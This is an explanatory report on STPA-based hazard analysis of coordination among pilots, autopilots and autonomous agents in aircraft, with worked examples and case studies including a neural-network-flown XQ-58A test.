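With ten controllers and two actions each, the first formula gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about two years of nonstop work. Kopeikin's algorithm addresses this through abstraction, treating many combinations as one for as long as the differences between them don't affect the answer. It also automates part of the search. The invented aircraft is small enough to show the principle by hand, but the steps below are a simplified illustration and don't reproduce Kopeikin's algorithm exactly.

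The analyst begins by treating P, R and A as one team. The only questions are whether anyone in the team commands a climb and whether anyone commands a descent. This reduces the 64 combinations to four cases:

| What the team does | Combinations included | Result with ground ahead and traffic above |
|---|---|---|
| Neither climb nor descent | 1 | Always hazardous |
| Descent only | 7 | Always hazardous |
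| Climb only | 7 | Depends on how many controllers climb |
| Both | 49 | Depends on how many controllers give each command |

The first two cases need no more work at this stage, because every combination in them leaves the aircraft too low. The other two contain both safe and hazardous combinations, so the analyst refines them by adding detail.

Before doing so, the analyst can prune combinations that the design makes impossible. P can't pull and push the same stick at once. If engineers also ensure that R and A each send only one command at a time, every controller has three options: climb, descend or do nothing. That leaves 3³, or 27 combinations. The analyst can now group them by how many controllers command a climb and how many command a descent. Each entry gives the height after one minute, with the number of combinations in brackets:

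| | No descents | One descent | Two descents | Three descents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No climbs** | 3,000 feet (1) | 2,500 feet (3) | 2,000 feet (3) | 1,500 feet (1) |
| **One climb** | 3,500 feet (3) | 3,000 feet (6) | 2,500 feet (3) | Impossible |
| **Two climbs** | 4,000 feet (3) | 3,500 feet (3) | Impossible | Impossible |
| **Three climbs** | 4,500 feet (1) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

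Grouping reduces the 27 combinations to ten groups to judge, and the two groups that end at 3,500 feet are safe. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten controllers with the same three options would have 59,049 combinations but only 66 groups.

The grouping works because the flight control system treats every controller's command alike. Suppose engineers changed the system so that any command from A overrode the others. The group with one climb and one descent would then have three possible outcomes. The aircraft would climb to 3,500 feet if A gave the climb command and descend to 2,500 feet if A gave the descent command. If A did nothing, the commands of P and R would cancel out and the aircraft would stay at 3,000 feet. The analyst would have to split the group by which controller gave each command. An analyst can safely set a group aside as harmless only when every combination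 in it is harmless.

Pruning can also remove a combination that could really occur. R might send a climb command while its previous descent command was still pending, like the command to close the bomb bay door, and the flight control system would then receive contradictory commands from the same controller. All 37 combinations that the analyst pruned include a contradiction of this kind. An analyst who prunes them should therefore record the design feature that rules them out, so that engineers who later change the software know what depends on it.

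A computer can generate the combinations instantly, but it can identify the unsafe ones only if it has a model of the aircraft and a precise definition of each hazard. *FASR* (2026) presents a tool that automatically finds all unsafe control actions, defined as undesirable deviations in a controller's actions, within the limits of what its formal model can represent. Its developers demonstrated the tool on an aircraft's braking control unit. To check the commands of P, R and A together, such a model would also need to include how the flight control system combines them. In the example, the system simply adds them, but real flight control software can have many modes and limits.

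### From a combination to its causes

Once engineers know which unsafe combination to prevent, they still need to find out how it might come about. Kopeikin and colleagues divide this search for causes into four steps, which the overlap can illustrate. In the overlap, P and R both command a climb, A does nothing, and the aircraft gets too close to the traffic above.

The analyst first considers what internal process could have led each controller to its part of the combination. P may have seen the hill and concluded that R was not responding. R may have followed its planned route, which rises at that point. The analyst keeps the two explanations together, because an explanation for P's climb is incomplete if it implies that P would have noticed R climbing.

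In the second step, the analyst looks for causes within each controller, called internal control factors. Kopeikin and colleagues' general diagram shows where to look. Both machines and people have models of the situation. Machines also have a control algorithm with a current mode and limited capacity, and people have limited capacity for mental processing. P might be too busy talking to air traffic control to attend to R's display. R might be in a mode that follows the route's planned heights without checking whether P has already started to climb.

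The third step covers collaborative control factors, which explain how the controllers' relationship made the combination possible. The nine dynamics serve as prompts:

| Dynamic | How it could lead P and R to climb together |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | P's model has R staying level, while R's plan already includes a climb |
| Lateral coordination | A has no way to tell R that traffic limits how far the aircraft can climb |
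| Mutually closing control loops | P relies on R's display to decide when to act, and the display updates only after R has started |
| Shared authority | Both can command a climb, and nothing prevents the flight control system from adding the commands |
| Transfer of authority | P moves the stick to take over, but moving the stick does not disengage R |
| Dynamic authority | R gains permission to climb automatically near high ground, and P does not expect it |
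| Dynamic hierarchy | P normally outranks R, but near the ground R ignores P's instruction to stop |
| Dynamic membership | P switched R off earlier, and R restarted after a brief loss of power |
| Dynamic connectivity | The link to P's display drops out, so the display still shows R in level flight |

Several of these could be true at once, and some describe nearly the same event, but they are worth separating because they call for different changes. For example, repairing the display link would not help a pilot who believes that moving the stick disengages R.

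The analysis considers other causal factors last. R's command might reach the flight control system late, just as P begins to climb, or rising air might lift the aircraft faster than either controller intended. Kopeikin and colleagues leave this part of STPA largely unchanged. Their additions concern how the controllers behave as a group, and the aircraft and the paths that carry commands and feedback still need much the same examination.

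### Writing a constraint and checking it

The analyst turns each scenario into a safety constraint, a statement of what the system must or must not do. The scenario in which P moves the stick without disengaging R suggests this one:

*While P is commanding a climb or descent, the flight control system must not act on climb or descent commands from R.*

This resolves the overlap. P's climb takes effect, R's does not, and the aircraft reaches 3,500 feet. But the constraint also changes the outcome of other combinations, so the analyst has to check the list again. Six of the 27 combinations were safe before the change, and only five are safe after it.

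The constraint makes two combinations safe, those in which P climbs, A does nothing and R either climbs or descends. It also makes three others dangerous, because they were safe only when two climbs and a descent added up to one climb. In the most worrying of these, P and R climb to clear the ground while A descends to avoid the traffic. The flight control system now ignores R, so the commands of P and A cancel out and the aircraft flies level towards the hill.

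The constraint can still be a good one despite the lower count. Two controllers climbing away from a hill they both know about is probably a common event, whereas the three lost combinations were safe only by luck. But the result shows that the constraint still needs work. Engineers might add that A must not command a descent towards terrain, which would require giving A terrain data. They would also have to decide what happens when P lets go of the stick. If P expects R to resume and it doesn't, the original gap returns.

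Kopeikin and colleagues want engineers to be able to trace every constraint back through the scenario and the unsafe combination to a hazard and a loss, and forward to design decisions, sorted by the nine dynamics, and the tests that will check them. If engineers later replaced addition with a priority rule in the invented aircraft, they could find and rework every result that had depended on addition.

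This record is structured as an intent specification, which describes a system at several levels. The top level gives the system's purpose, the next its main principles, and the lower levels its architecture, components and operation. Each level explains why the level below it exists. Kopeikin and colleagues apply STPA-Teaming at the second level, while the design is still a concept. They criticise current practice for analysing hardware, software and people separately, and for doing much of the work too late to influence the design. For the invented aircraft, deciding early that A needs terrain data might mean adding one input, whereas deciding this after certification could mean retraining A and repeating its tests.

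Tracing only works if different analysts write scenarios in a comparable form, but plain STPA gives them a lot of freedom. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) recommends building a few broad scenarios and then refining them, and counts Kopeikin's thesis among the projects that tested the approach over eight years. The approach is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers see where a set of scenarios has gaps. A later version, in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), is more rigorous and easier to repeat, but it has more steps and takes longer to teach. STPA-Teaming adds its own steps, so its extra coverage takes more of the analysts' time.

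### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together

Kopeikin tested the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, for instance, hopes to develop an uncrewed aircraft that can act as a wingman, a role fighter pilots now perform. It could do long searches in which a person's attention would fade, and it would keep people out of an enemy's firing range. It would also have to make some decisions itself, and its human partners would have to take those into account when making their own.

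Analysts had already applied plain STPA to this kind of system. Robertson (2019), in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, criticised earlier studies of autonomous aircraft for calculating the probability of component failures instead of looking for hazards. Robertson's analysis covered interactions between components and traced each requirement to a hazard and a loss. It also covered security, because an enemy with access to the team's images or communications could defeat the mission and prepare a counterattack. Elias Johnson (2022), in *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, studied a related arrangement in which one operator supervises several uncrewed aircraft. Limited human attention is a central problem there, as in the example of the operator who is always reviewing a new proposal.

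Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a crewed-uncrewed team that had already been through a hazard analysis, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. This extension of STPA directs analysts to how controllers collaborate, so one would expect it to find more causal factors there.

Suppose a flight leader stops watching one part of the sky because the uncrewed wingman is covering it. The wingman then loses its radio link and follows a rule to return to base. Analysts who examined the wingman and the leader separately might approve both the rule, since returning is a sensible response to a lost link, and the division of work. Together, they leave part of the sky unwatched, and the leader receives no message about it. The prompts for dynamic connectivity and dynamic membership would both lead an analyst to this gap.

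Kopeikin's comparison used the same system for both analyses, so differences between two aircraft can't explain the result. It is the most direct evidence so far that STPA-Teaming adds something to an existing analysis. But a second analysis of any design is likely to find something new, if only because the analyst has more time and can build on the first. The inventor of a method is also better than most people at getting results from it. A fairer test would give two independent teams the same design and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA-Teaming. The comparison should also include how many of the new factors led to design changes, since a long list can contain several versions of one problem.

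### A laser link between aircraft

In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop (2024) applies the method beyond its inventor's own case, to an early concept for sending data between military aircraft by laser. Lasers can make communication more secure and efficient than existing links, but each end needs a clear line of sight and has to point very accurately. The atmosphere can also weaken the beam. Two moving aircraft therefore have to coordinate closely to establish and keep a connection.

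Bishop set out to prevent loss of communication, whether or not it led to a crash or injury, and used both plain STPA and STPA-Teaming. Bishop found scenarios that began with failed components, others that began with unsafe decisions inside one controller, and others in which coordination between controllers was at fault.

In a simplified version of the pointing problem, poor coordination alone could break the link. Each aircraft can either sweep its laser across the sky to find the other or hold its receiver still and wait. They connect when one sweeps and the other waits. If both wait, neither finds the other, and if both sweep, their beams and receivers may keep missing each other. The climb over the hill had the same structure, because exactly one controller had to act. Both aircraft's equipment could work perfectly, and testing either aircraft against a partner that always waited would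 not reveal the problem.

Bishop's results were recommendations for the system's requirements, architecture, plan of operation and later tests. At that stage there was no finished equipment whose failure rates engineers could measure, so a method based on component reliability would have had little data to use. The analysts needed to know only who could give which commands and what each controller would be able to observe. But analysts working this early cannot check their scenarios against a flying system. Some scenarios may prove impossible once engineers have chosen the equipment, and that equipment may add controllers or commands that were not on the original list.

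## How is flawed coordination analysed?

When two aircraft try to connect by laser and both decide to wait, neither has made a mistake on its own, because the right choice for each depends on what the other does. Such decision-makers are interdependent, and coordination is whatever makes their choices fit together. In the 2017 MIT thesis *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Kip Johnson argued that safety then results partly from coordination, and that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on examining it. Johnson added steps to STPA for examining coordination and called the result STPA-Coordination. Johnson similarly extended CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), which investigators use after an accident.

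### Why coordination is more than communication

The conference presentation *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) gives the method's starting point as "Coordination ≠ communication". The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen heard and discussed both of their instructions but had no clear rule for choosing between them, and hearing either instruction again could not have given them one.

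Coordination can also work without messages. Pilots who navigate by sight in the United States generally cruise at odd thousands of feet plus 500 when heading east (such as 5,500 feet) and even thousands plus 500 when heading west (such as 6,500 feet). Two pilots on opposite courses therefore stay at least 1,000 feet apart even if neither has a radio.

On the invented aircraft, engineers might respond to the conflict between R and A by having each machine report its next command to the other. If A reports a climb and R reports a descent, each machine has accurate information about the other, but the aircraft is no safer until the engineers also decide which command takes priority.

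STPA-Coordination keeps the outline of STPA. As Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, apply it, analysts look for unsafe control actions under each of nine elements of coordination. Johnson's guidance combines the nine elements with four cases of flawed coordination. Stensrud and colleagues name five of the elements, which an analyst could turn into questions about P, R and A:

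| Element | A question for the invented aircraft |
|---|---|
| Authority | If P sets a height limit, must R obey it, or does R weigh it against battery charge? |
| Communication | How would R learn that A has begun to avoid traffic? |
| Feedback | After P tells R to stop descending, what shows P that R has stopped? |
| Predictability | Can P tell whether A will climb or descend before it does so? |
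| Common understanding | Do P, R and A agree on when an encounter with traffic is over? |

The last question could lead to this scenario. P tells R to resume its route "when clear of traffic". R has no traffic data, so its developers designed it to resume once the aircraft stops changing height. A stops climbing as soon as it has the minimum separation, while the other aircraft is still passing underneath, so R descends towards that aircraft.

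Plain STPA would probably list R's descent as unsafe, but the question about common understanding leads the analyst more directly to the cause, which is that "clear" has two meanings. Giving R a better altimeter would not fix this. One remedy would be to let a single controller declare the encounter over and make the others wait for that signal.

### Drones in shared airspace and a Patriot battery

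Johnson tried STPA-Coordination on the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, for which an official functional hazard analysis already existed. In a functional hazard analysis, engineers list a system's functions and ask what would follow if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. Johnson compared the two sets of results and reports that STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous coordination and further recommendations.

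Suppose an uncrewed aircraft turns right to avoid a crewed one. At the same moment, an air traffic controller, who cannot see the uncrewed aircraft's decision, turns the crewed one into the same airspace. The avoidance function worked, and so did the controller's radio and radar. An analyst who went through a list of functions and asked only how each might fail would have little reason to consider the two turns together.

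Johnson's other case study is about the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army used in the 2003 Iraq war. FlightGlobal reported in 2004 that Patriot batteries had shot down two coalition aircraft after wrongly identifying them as hostile. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot's radar after becoming a target itself.

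In the F-16 incident, two parts of the same coalition treated each other as threats. Better identification equipment might have helped, but an analyst of coordination would also examine who had to tell the batteries which friendly aircraft would pass and when, and who had to tell pilots where the batteries were and what behaviour might look hostile to them. The pilots who shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994 lacked the same kind of information.

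Johnson applied CAST-Coordination to a Patriot friendly-fire loss from the war and compared the result with the government's accident reports. Johnson concludes that the extended method was better at identifying influences on the accident and generating recommendations. McCarthy had examined the Tornado's loss in another MIT thesis, using STAMP without the coordination steps.

Johnson calls the results of the two case studies "promising", which seems about right. Both studies compared the method with official analyses of real problems, which gave it a serious baseline to improve on. But, as with STPA-Teaming, the method's inventor carried out the analyses. The Patriot study also had the benefit of hindsight, because anyone analysing an old accident can start from the official investigators' findings.

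### An AI wingman

*A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (Pennington, 2024), a master's thesis that Johnson supervised at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, reports the largest published count of results. Pennington applied STPA-Coordination to the "Loyal Wingman", a planned AI-controlled aircraft that would fight alongside human pilots. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which Pennington reduced to 83 design considerations.

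Coordination is especially hard in this setting because an enemy may jam the radio. Suppose a pilot and a wingman face two hostile aircraft and have to choose targets without talking. If both attack the nearer one, the other is free to attack them. A rule that the wingman always takes the aircraft on the left would settle this, but only if the pilot and wingman have detected the same two aircraft. If the wingman's sensors also show a third, further to the left, the wingman attacks that one, and nobody attacks the aircraft the pilot left to the wingman.

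Pennington recorded the analysis in SysML, a diagram language engineers use to describe whole systems, instead of ordinary documents. An extension called RAAML, which the standards body Object Management Group published in 2023, adds elements for safety analysis. Its supplementary guidance on STPA had only six pages and ten images. Pennington proposed changes to this guidance, partly to make room for the coordination steps.

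Kopeikin and colleagues want engineers to trace results through a design, and a model makes this easier. If designers later remove the message in which the wingman reports its target, the software can find every scenario and requirement that relied on it. Pennington and colleagues observed several benefits, including this traceability and easier revision.

The modelling reportedly took 54 hours in total, or about 11 minutes for each of the 290 scenarios and factors. That is fast, but it covers only one analyst's modelling, not the work of turning 83 considerations into a design. The early steps may have gone faster with practice, while the later ones needed more creativity and knowledge of the system. The counts show that the method is productive, but not how many of the 83 considerations plain STPA would also have produced.

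*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's approach. The journal *Safety Science* published it online in October 2025 and in the January 2026 volume. Stensrud and colleagues cite it as evidence that the method can model complex interactions between people and AI agents, including in air combat.

A real purchasing programme has also used STPA-Coordination. Shea (2025), in *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements*, followed its use on a small military drone between the formal reviews of the preliminary and detailed designs. Shea also matched its outputs to the parts of the US military's standard process for system safety. This matching is probably necessary, because a programme office that has to satisfy the standard can't easily adopt a method whose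 results don't fit it.

### One operator and a plan that never holds still

A wingman's pilot has one partner, but some drone operators have many. Operators could control only four or five vehicles directly in early studies, but could supervise around 12 if automation did the flying. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined this arrangement using plain STPA. (The first author is Elias Johnson, not the Johnson who developed STPA-Coordination.)

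The study gives several reasons why a plan might no longer be suitable by the time the operator approves it or the drones carry it out. The fleet controller's constant revisions can keep the operator reviewing forever. A plan may also become urgent while it waits for approval, with nothing to alert the operator. Finally, it may become outdated between approval and execution, for instance because interference delays the command.

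Some invented numbers show how the endless review could happen without anyone being slow. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds per drone to review a plan, and each drone meets something that calls for a new plan once every 6 minutes. If these events are evenly spaced, the two times change with the size of the fleet as follows:

| Drones | Time to review a plan | Time until the next plan |
|---|---|---|
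| 4 | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 8 | 40 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 9 | 45 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 12 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

The operator keeps up with eight drones but falls permanently behind with nine. Each added drone makes every plan longer to review and makes the next plan arrive sooner, so the workload grows with the square of the number of drones. A test with four drones would not reveal the problem.

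Each revision may well improve the plan, and the two controllers communicate constantly, but they have no agreement about how long a proposal stays open. Johnson and colleagues recommend that the system must never enter a state in which perpetual updates keep the operator from giving input. Freezing the plan during a review would meet this requirement. However, the drones and their surroundings would keep changing, so the operator could approve an outdated plan, which is one of the other scenarios on the list.

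The study therefore attaches questions to the recommendation. If time passes between approval and execution, which controller has to check that the command is still appropriate? When may an operator approve a plan in advance? The analysis of the whole system found 130 causal scenarios and led to 65 recommendations and 64 questions. It is reasonable to have so many questions about such an abstract design, since the answers depend on details nobody had yet chosen. Johnson and colleagues also want analysts to repeat STPA after each change, in case the change introduces new hazards.

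P could face a small version of this problem if R needed permission for every altitude change. R might revise its request with each new wind forecast, and A's manoeuvres would trigger further revisions.

### Three drones and two roles

Stensrud and colleagues watched people do this kind of work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which trains operators for a group of drones called Valkyrie. The drones can autonomously avoid collisions, land precisely and search for objects. The five-day certification course consists of a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying.

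Operators managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The Mission Operator assigned tasks and studied what the drones found, while the Vehicle Operator handled launches, landings and batteries. Operators sometimes misjudged whether a command was an order or a suggestion from a peer, particularly during role changes. These misjudgments delayed tasks and left the two operators with different expectations. For example, "Bring drone 2 back" might be an order from the person managing the batteries but only a request from the person running the search. Just after a switch, the listener could easily interpret the command according to the old roles.

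Alerts about events such as a "new detection" were useful, but with several drones they also sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. Operators have to pick out a message like "drone 2 low battery" from all the others. Stensrud and colleagues recommend filtering alerts by priority and making the interface show more clearly who has authority over what.

The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link was lost or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would favour and whether it would persist with a task. P might likewise be unable to predict A, even when A does its job.

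Stensrud and colleagues also drew the team as a network, with tasks as the nodes and flows of information, commands and coordination as the links. The network could reveal a bottleneck that a control hierarchy does not show. For instance, if all battery information goes through the Vehicle Operator, a role change briefly interrupts it for the whole team.

The evidence is thin and comes mainly from two sessions on 1 February 2024. High wind gusts interrupted one, and the detailed analysis covers only the other, which went ahead in poor visibility under low cloud. Stensrud and colleagues do not report how often each problem occurred, so the sessions show that role confusion and alert overload can happen but not that they are common. They also say that the method gave a more complete analysis than less structured approaches could, and that the resulting changes directly improved how operators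 worked, but they report no rival analysis of the same sessions and no measurements from before and after the changes.

Still, alerts overwhelmed some operators who had at most three drones, a quarter of the earlier estimate for supervision. These operators were on a training course, so the two figures aren't really comparable. The number of drones may also be a poor guide to workload, because one drone can produce a dozen alerts and another none.

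### The two extensions on one conflict

STPA-Coordination and STPA-Teaming both derive from STPA and would often lead an analyst to the same causes. Two of the nine dynamics in STPA-Teaming, lateral coordination and cognitive alignment, overlap considerably with communication and common understanding in STPA-Coordination. The methods differ mainly in where the analyst begins, and one encounter on the invented aircraft shows why that could matter.

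The aircraft is level at 3,000 feet. Another is approaching at the same height, and a third is about to cross overhead at 4,000 feet. In this example, 500 feet of vertical separation is safe. Each climb or descent command changes the height by 500 feet before the paths cross, and the flight control system adds the commands together. A commands a climb to avoid the approaching aircraft, R commands a descent to find a weaker headwind, and P waits.

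An analyst using STPA-Teaming first asks which combinations of commands would be hazardous. A climb command from A and a descent command from R cancel out, so the analyst lists that combination and then looks for its causes. An analyst using STPA-Coordination first asks which decision-makers depend on one another and what keeps their decisions compatible. R and A both choose the aircraft's height, yet they have no link, no shared data about traffic and no rule of priority. This analyst would therefore find the relationship between R and A unsound before considering any particular pair of commands.

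Both analysts catch this conflict. They could easily part ways over two variations on it:

| What happens | Judged by the combination of commands | Judged by the coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A climbs and R descends | Hazardous: the aircraft stays at 3,000 feet | Flawed: nothing reconciles the two machines |
| R descends, while A and P do nothing | Safe: the aircraft reaches 2,500 feet | Flawed: R has no traffic data and was lucky |
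| A climbs, and R climbs because A told it to | Hazardous: the aircraft reaches 4,000 feet | Apparently sound: R received the message and followed it |
| A climbs, and R waits because A told it to | Safe: the aircraft reaches 3,500 feet | Sound |

In the second row, the descent happens to avoid the traffic, so an analyst who starts from hazardous combinations has no reason to ask why R chose it. On another day, the same forecast could lead R to stay level. The analyst would find that case only by reaching it separately on the list, but anyone who asks what R bases its choice on would see at once that the traffic data is missing.

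The third row shows a problem that good coordination can hide. Suppose engineers have added a link between the machines and a rule that R must support A's manoeuvre. A has clear authority, its message arrives, and both machines are set to avoid the same traffic at 3,000 feet. But if both command a climb, their combined effect takes the aircraft to the height of the one crossing overhead. An analyst using STPA-Coordination still looks for unsafe control actions and might notice this. A list of combinations makes it much harder to overlook, because two simultaneous climbs have their own entry.

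The choice of method also depends on who is in the system. Kopeikin built STPA-Teaming around gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority within a team. It suits P, R and A because all three can command the same climb. STPA-Coordination seems the better starting point when the decision-makers are spread across organisations and rarely command the same thing. For example, A's manufacturer might release an update without telling R's manufacturer. That decision may change how R and A behave together, but it would not appear in any combination of climb and descent commands.

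For an aircraft like this one, engineers would do well to use both methods, starting with STPA-Coordination while they can still choose which controllers are linked and which has priority. They could then use STPA-Teaming to check what the controllers might do together under those arrangements. In the third row, this check would show that the new rule must make R hold its own commands during A's climb instead of adding to the climb.

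## What did the analysis of an aircraft flown by a neural network find?

In 2023, testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepared to let a neural network fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet unrelated to the Norwegian drones of the same name. Because the aircraft and the network already existed, the testers had little of the freedom that designers have to choose which controllers to link and which takes priority. Bowers, a tester from the squadron involved, and Thomas, an MIT specialist in STPA, used the method to look for hazards before the first flight.

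That three-hour flight took place on 25 July 2023. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, it was the first time the laboratory's machine-learning agents had flown this aircraft. Developers had trained them by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually adjusts to score higher. Their preparation included flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries a pilot, and millions of hours in simulation.

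Bowers and Thomas list three reasons for caution. Engineers can struggle to explain why such an agent acts as it does. The agents also had to transfer what they had learned in simulation to a real aircraft. Finally, the aircraft and the agents came from completely separate development programmes.

### Who could act on the aircraft

The control structure contains four people and four pieces of software:

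| Controller | What it can do | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | Tell the team to start the next test, abort, begin a recovery, or avoid weather and other aircraft | Voice reports |
| Remote pilot | Turn autonomy mode on or off, fly the aircraft, begin a recovery | The aircraft's state, whether autonomy mode is on, the reason for any automatic disable |
| Autonomy operator | Load the agent's task, disable the agent | The status of the aircraft and the agent, the agent's commands, whether the agent is in control |
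| Chase pilot, in another aircraft | Report weather and nearby aircraft by voice | The view outside, voice messages |
| Agent | Command roll rate, g-load and throttle; request control; disable itself | Consent to take control, the aircraft's state and limits |
| Command limiters | Reduce any agent command that is too large | Airspeed, altitude, g-load |
| Automatic disable function | Disconnect the agent | Airspeed, altitude, g-load, attitude |
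| Transition manoeuvre automation | Level the wings and nose, steady the speed, give control to the remote pilot | Airspeed, altitude, g-load, roll, pitch |

The agent sets the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and G-load (the wings' lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight), but only after it has requested control and the flight computer has accepted the request.

Four controllers can end the agent's control: the remote pilot, the autonomy operator, the automatic disable function and the agent itself. This form of shared authority is relatively safe because their commands all have the same effect and so can't conflict. The risk comes afterwards, when somebody has to fly the aircraft and has to know that they are the one flying it.

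### Three layers of protection and a black box

The testers already had three layers of protection. First, the aircraft itself clipped the agent's commands and disconnected the agent if the aircraft exceeded its speed or altitude limits. Second, the agent had trained to stay within the limits and would disable itself if it exceeded them. The third layer was the test procedures. The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if the aircraft passed an abort limit, and the team was briefed on unsafe things the agent might do.

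Bowers and Thomas call this arrangement the "Autonomy Safety Sandbox" and analysed it in three sessions. The first consisted of four days of training and analysis and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days, including training, and added the AI. The third lasted two days and covered the AI in more detail.

The analysts treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the sandbox could handle every situation that might result, so they didn't need to explain the network or predict its choices. The agent can affect the aircraft only through the commands in the table, which limits what "anything" can include. The analysis would still apply if developers retrained the network, provided those commands and the mechanisms around them stayed the same.

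Taken strictly, the assumption that the network could do anything removes one of the three layers, because the network could ignore its training and the agent might fail to disable itself. Only the aircraft's mechanisms and the people would remain. This is a harsh test of the sandbox, but a sensible one for a first flight, when nobody knows how well the training will transfer.

Treating the agent as a black box prevents analysts from identifying causes inside it. Suppose an agent had trained only with full fuel tanks and handled the aircraft badly when they were nearly empty. A black-box analysis would include the bad handling as a possibility, but it would not lead anyone to add low-fuel flights to the training. Analysts could use it to recommend better protection around the agent, but not improvements to the agent itself.

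### Safe commands that make an unsafe manoeuvre

The command limiters checked the size of each command. Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters did not prevent unsafe combinations of commands or account for the agent's earlier commands.

Some invented limits show how a combination could get through. Suppose the limiters allow a g-load of up to 3 and a roll rate of up to 60 degrees per second. For an aircraft travelling horizontally, the vertical acceleration is:

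vertical acceleration = (g-load × cosine of the bank angle − 1) × g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a positive result is upwards.

| Bank angle | With a g-load of 1 | With a g-load of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (wings level) | 0 | 2 g upwards |
| 60° | 0.5 g downwards | 0.5 g upwards |
| 180° (upside down) | 2 g downwards | 4 g downwards |

An agent that rolls at the permitted 60 degrees per second for three seconds turns the aircraft upside down. If it then commands the permitted 3 g, the pull that would have made an upright aircraft climb drives it towards the ground. One second later the aircraft is descending at more than 7,000 feet per minute. The limiters clip neither command, because both are within the limits.

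Tighter limits would not be a good solution, because a limit low enough to make the pull harmless when the aircraft is upside down would also stop the agent from turning tightly or pulling out of a dive.

The limiters' lack of memory allows a different problem, which Bowers and Thomas call "divergent oscillatory control inputs". With the same invented limits, suppose the agent reverses its roll every second, going right at 10 degrees per second, then left at 20, right at 30, left at 40, right at 50 and left at 60. The bank reaches 10 degrees on each side, then 20, then 30, yet all six commands are within the limit. An agent could do this if the real aircraft responded more slowly than the simulated one, so that each correction came too late and the next had to be larger. A person watching would probably recognise the pattern after a few swings, but the limiters can't detect it because they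 check each command separately.

Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres. An aircraft with two learned controllers would need it more, because limiters that checked R and A separately would allow both climbs.

### A safeguard that was hard to test

The automatic disable function had altitude and airspeed limits that the testers could not easily change, so they could only check that it worked by flying the aircraft to those limits.

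Suppose the lowest permitted altitude is 5,000 feet. If the limit were adjustable, testers could set it to 15,000 feet for one flight, descend through that height and see whether the function disconnected the agent. If it failed, they would still have 10,000 feet to take over before reaching the lowest permitted altitude. With a fixed limit, the function's first real test would come at 5,000 feet, where a failure would do the most harm.

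Bowers and Thomas recommend making limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design. Someone could leave an adjustable limit at the wrong value after a test, but a pre-flight check could catch that mistake, while no ground check can fully replace seeing the function work in flight.

The fixed limits could also cause a problem after a disconnection, because the transition automation steadies the aircraft at its current speed. If the disable function had disconnected the agent because the aircraft was too slow, the aircraft would stay slow until the remote pilot acted. Bowers and Thomas do not include this among their findings, and it would be harmless if the speed limit left enough margin, but analysts can raise this kind of question only when they consider the two safeguards together.

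### "Autonomy mode" did not mean that the agent was flying

The remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control.

The handover procedure suggests how this could happen. The remote pilot turns on autonomy mode, the agent requests control, and the flight computer grants it. If the agent never makes the request, or the computer denies it, the mode may be on with no agent flying. A remote pilot who relied on the display might then wait for the agent to turn the aircraft when it was not in control. An earlier example had the same gap in control because P let go of the stick before R had engaged.

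The diagram appears to send the missing information to the autonomy operator, who could see the agent's commands and whether it was in control. But the remote pilot, who had to take over, would have depended on a voice message from the operator. A busy radio channel or a moment's inattention could leave the two with different beliefs about who was flying. The remote pilot would also have trouble telling whether a sluggish turn was what the agent had commanded or the result of a limiter clipping its command.

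Bowers and Thomas recommend an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. This would be useful even if the agent were perfect, because the agent would still have to take control and give it back.

A Dutch test team found almost the same flaw in an aircraft with no learned controller. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner describe the aircraft, a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. An indicator showed that its automatic guidance system was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had. The team's remedy was for the operator to expect, when switching from manual control, that the guidance system would *not* take over. That is a sound habit, but the operator has to remember it every time. A light showing whether the guidance system was in control would not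 depend on the operator's memory.

### How much the case shows

None of the three findings depends on a defect inside the neural network. The limiters could pass a dangerous sequence from any source, and the disable function would be hard to test no matter what it disconnected. The problem with autonomy mode arose between the flight computer and a person. These findings support the view that many hazards in such an aircraft arise between controllers, but the support is limited. The analysts chose to study flight test operations and not the agent's internals, so they were unlikely to find a defect inside the network.

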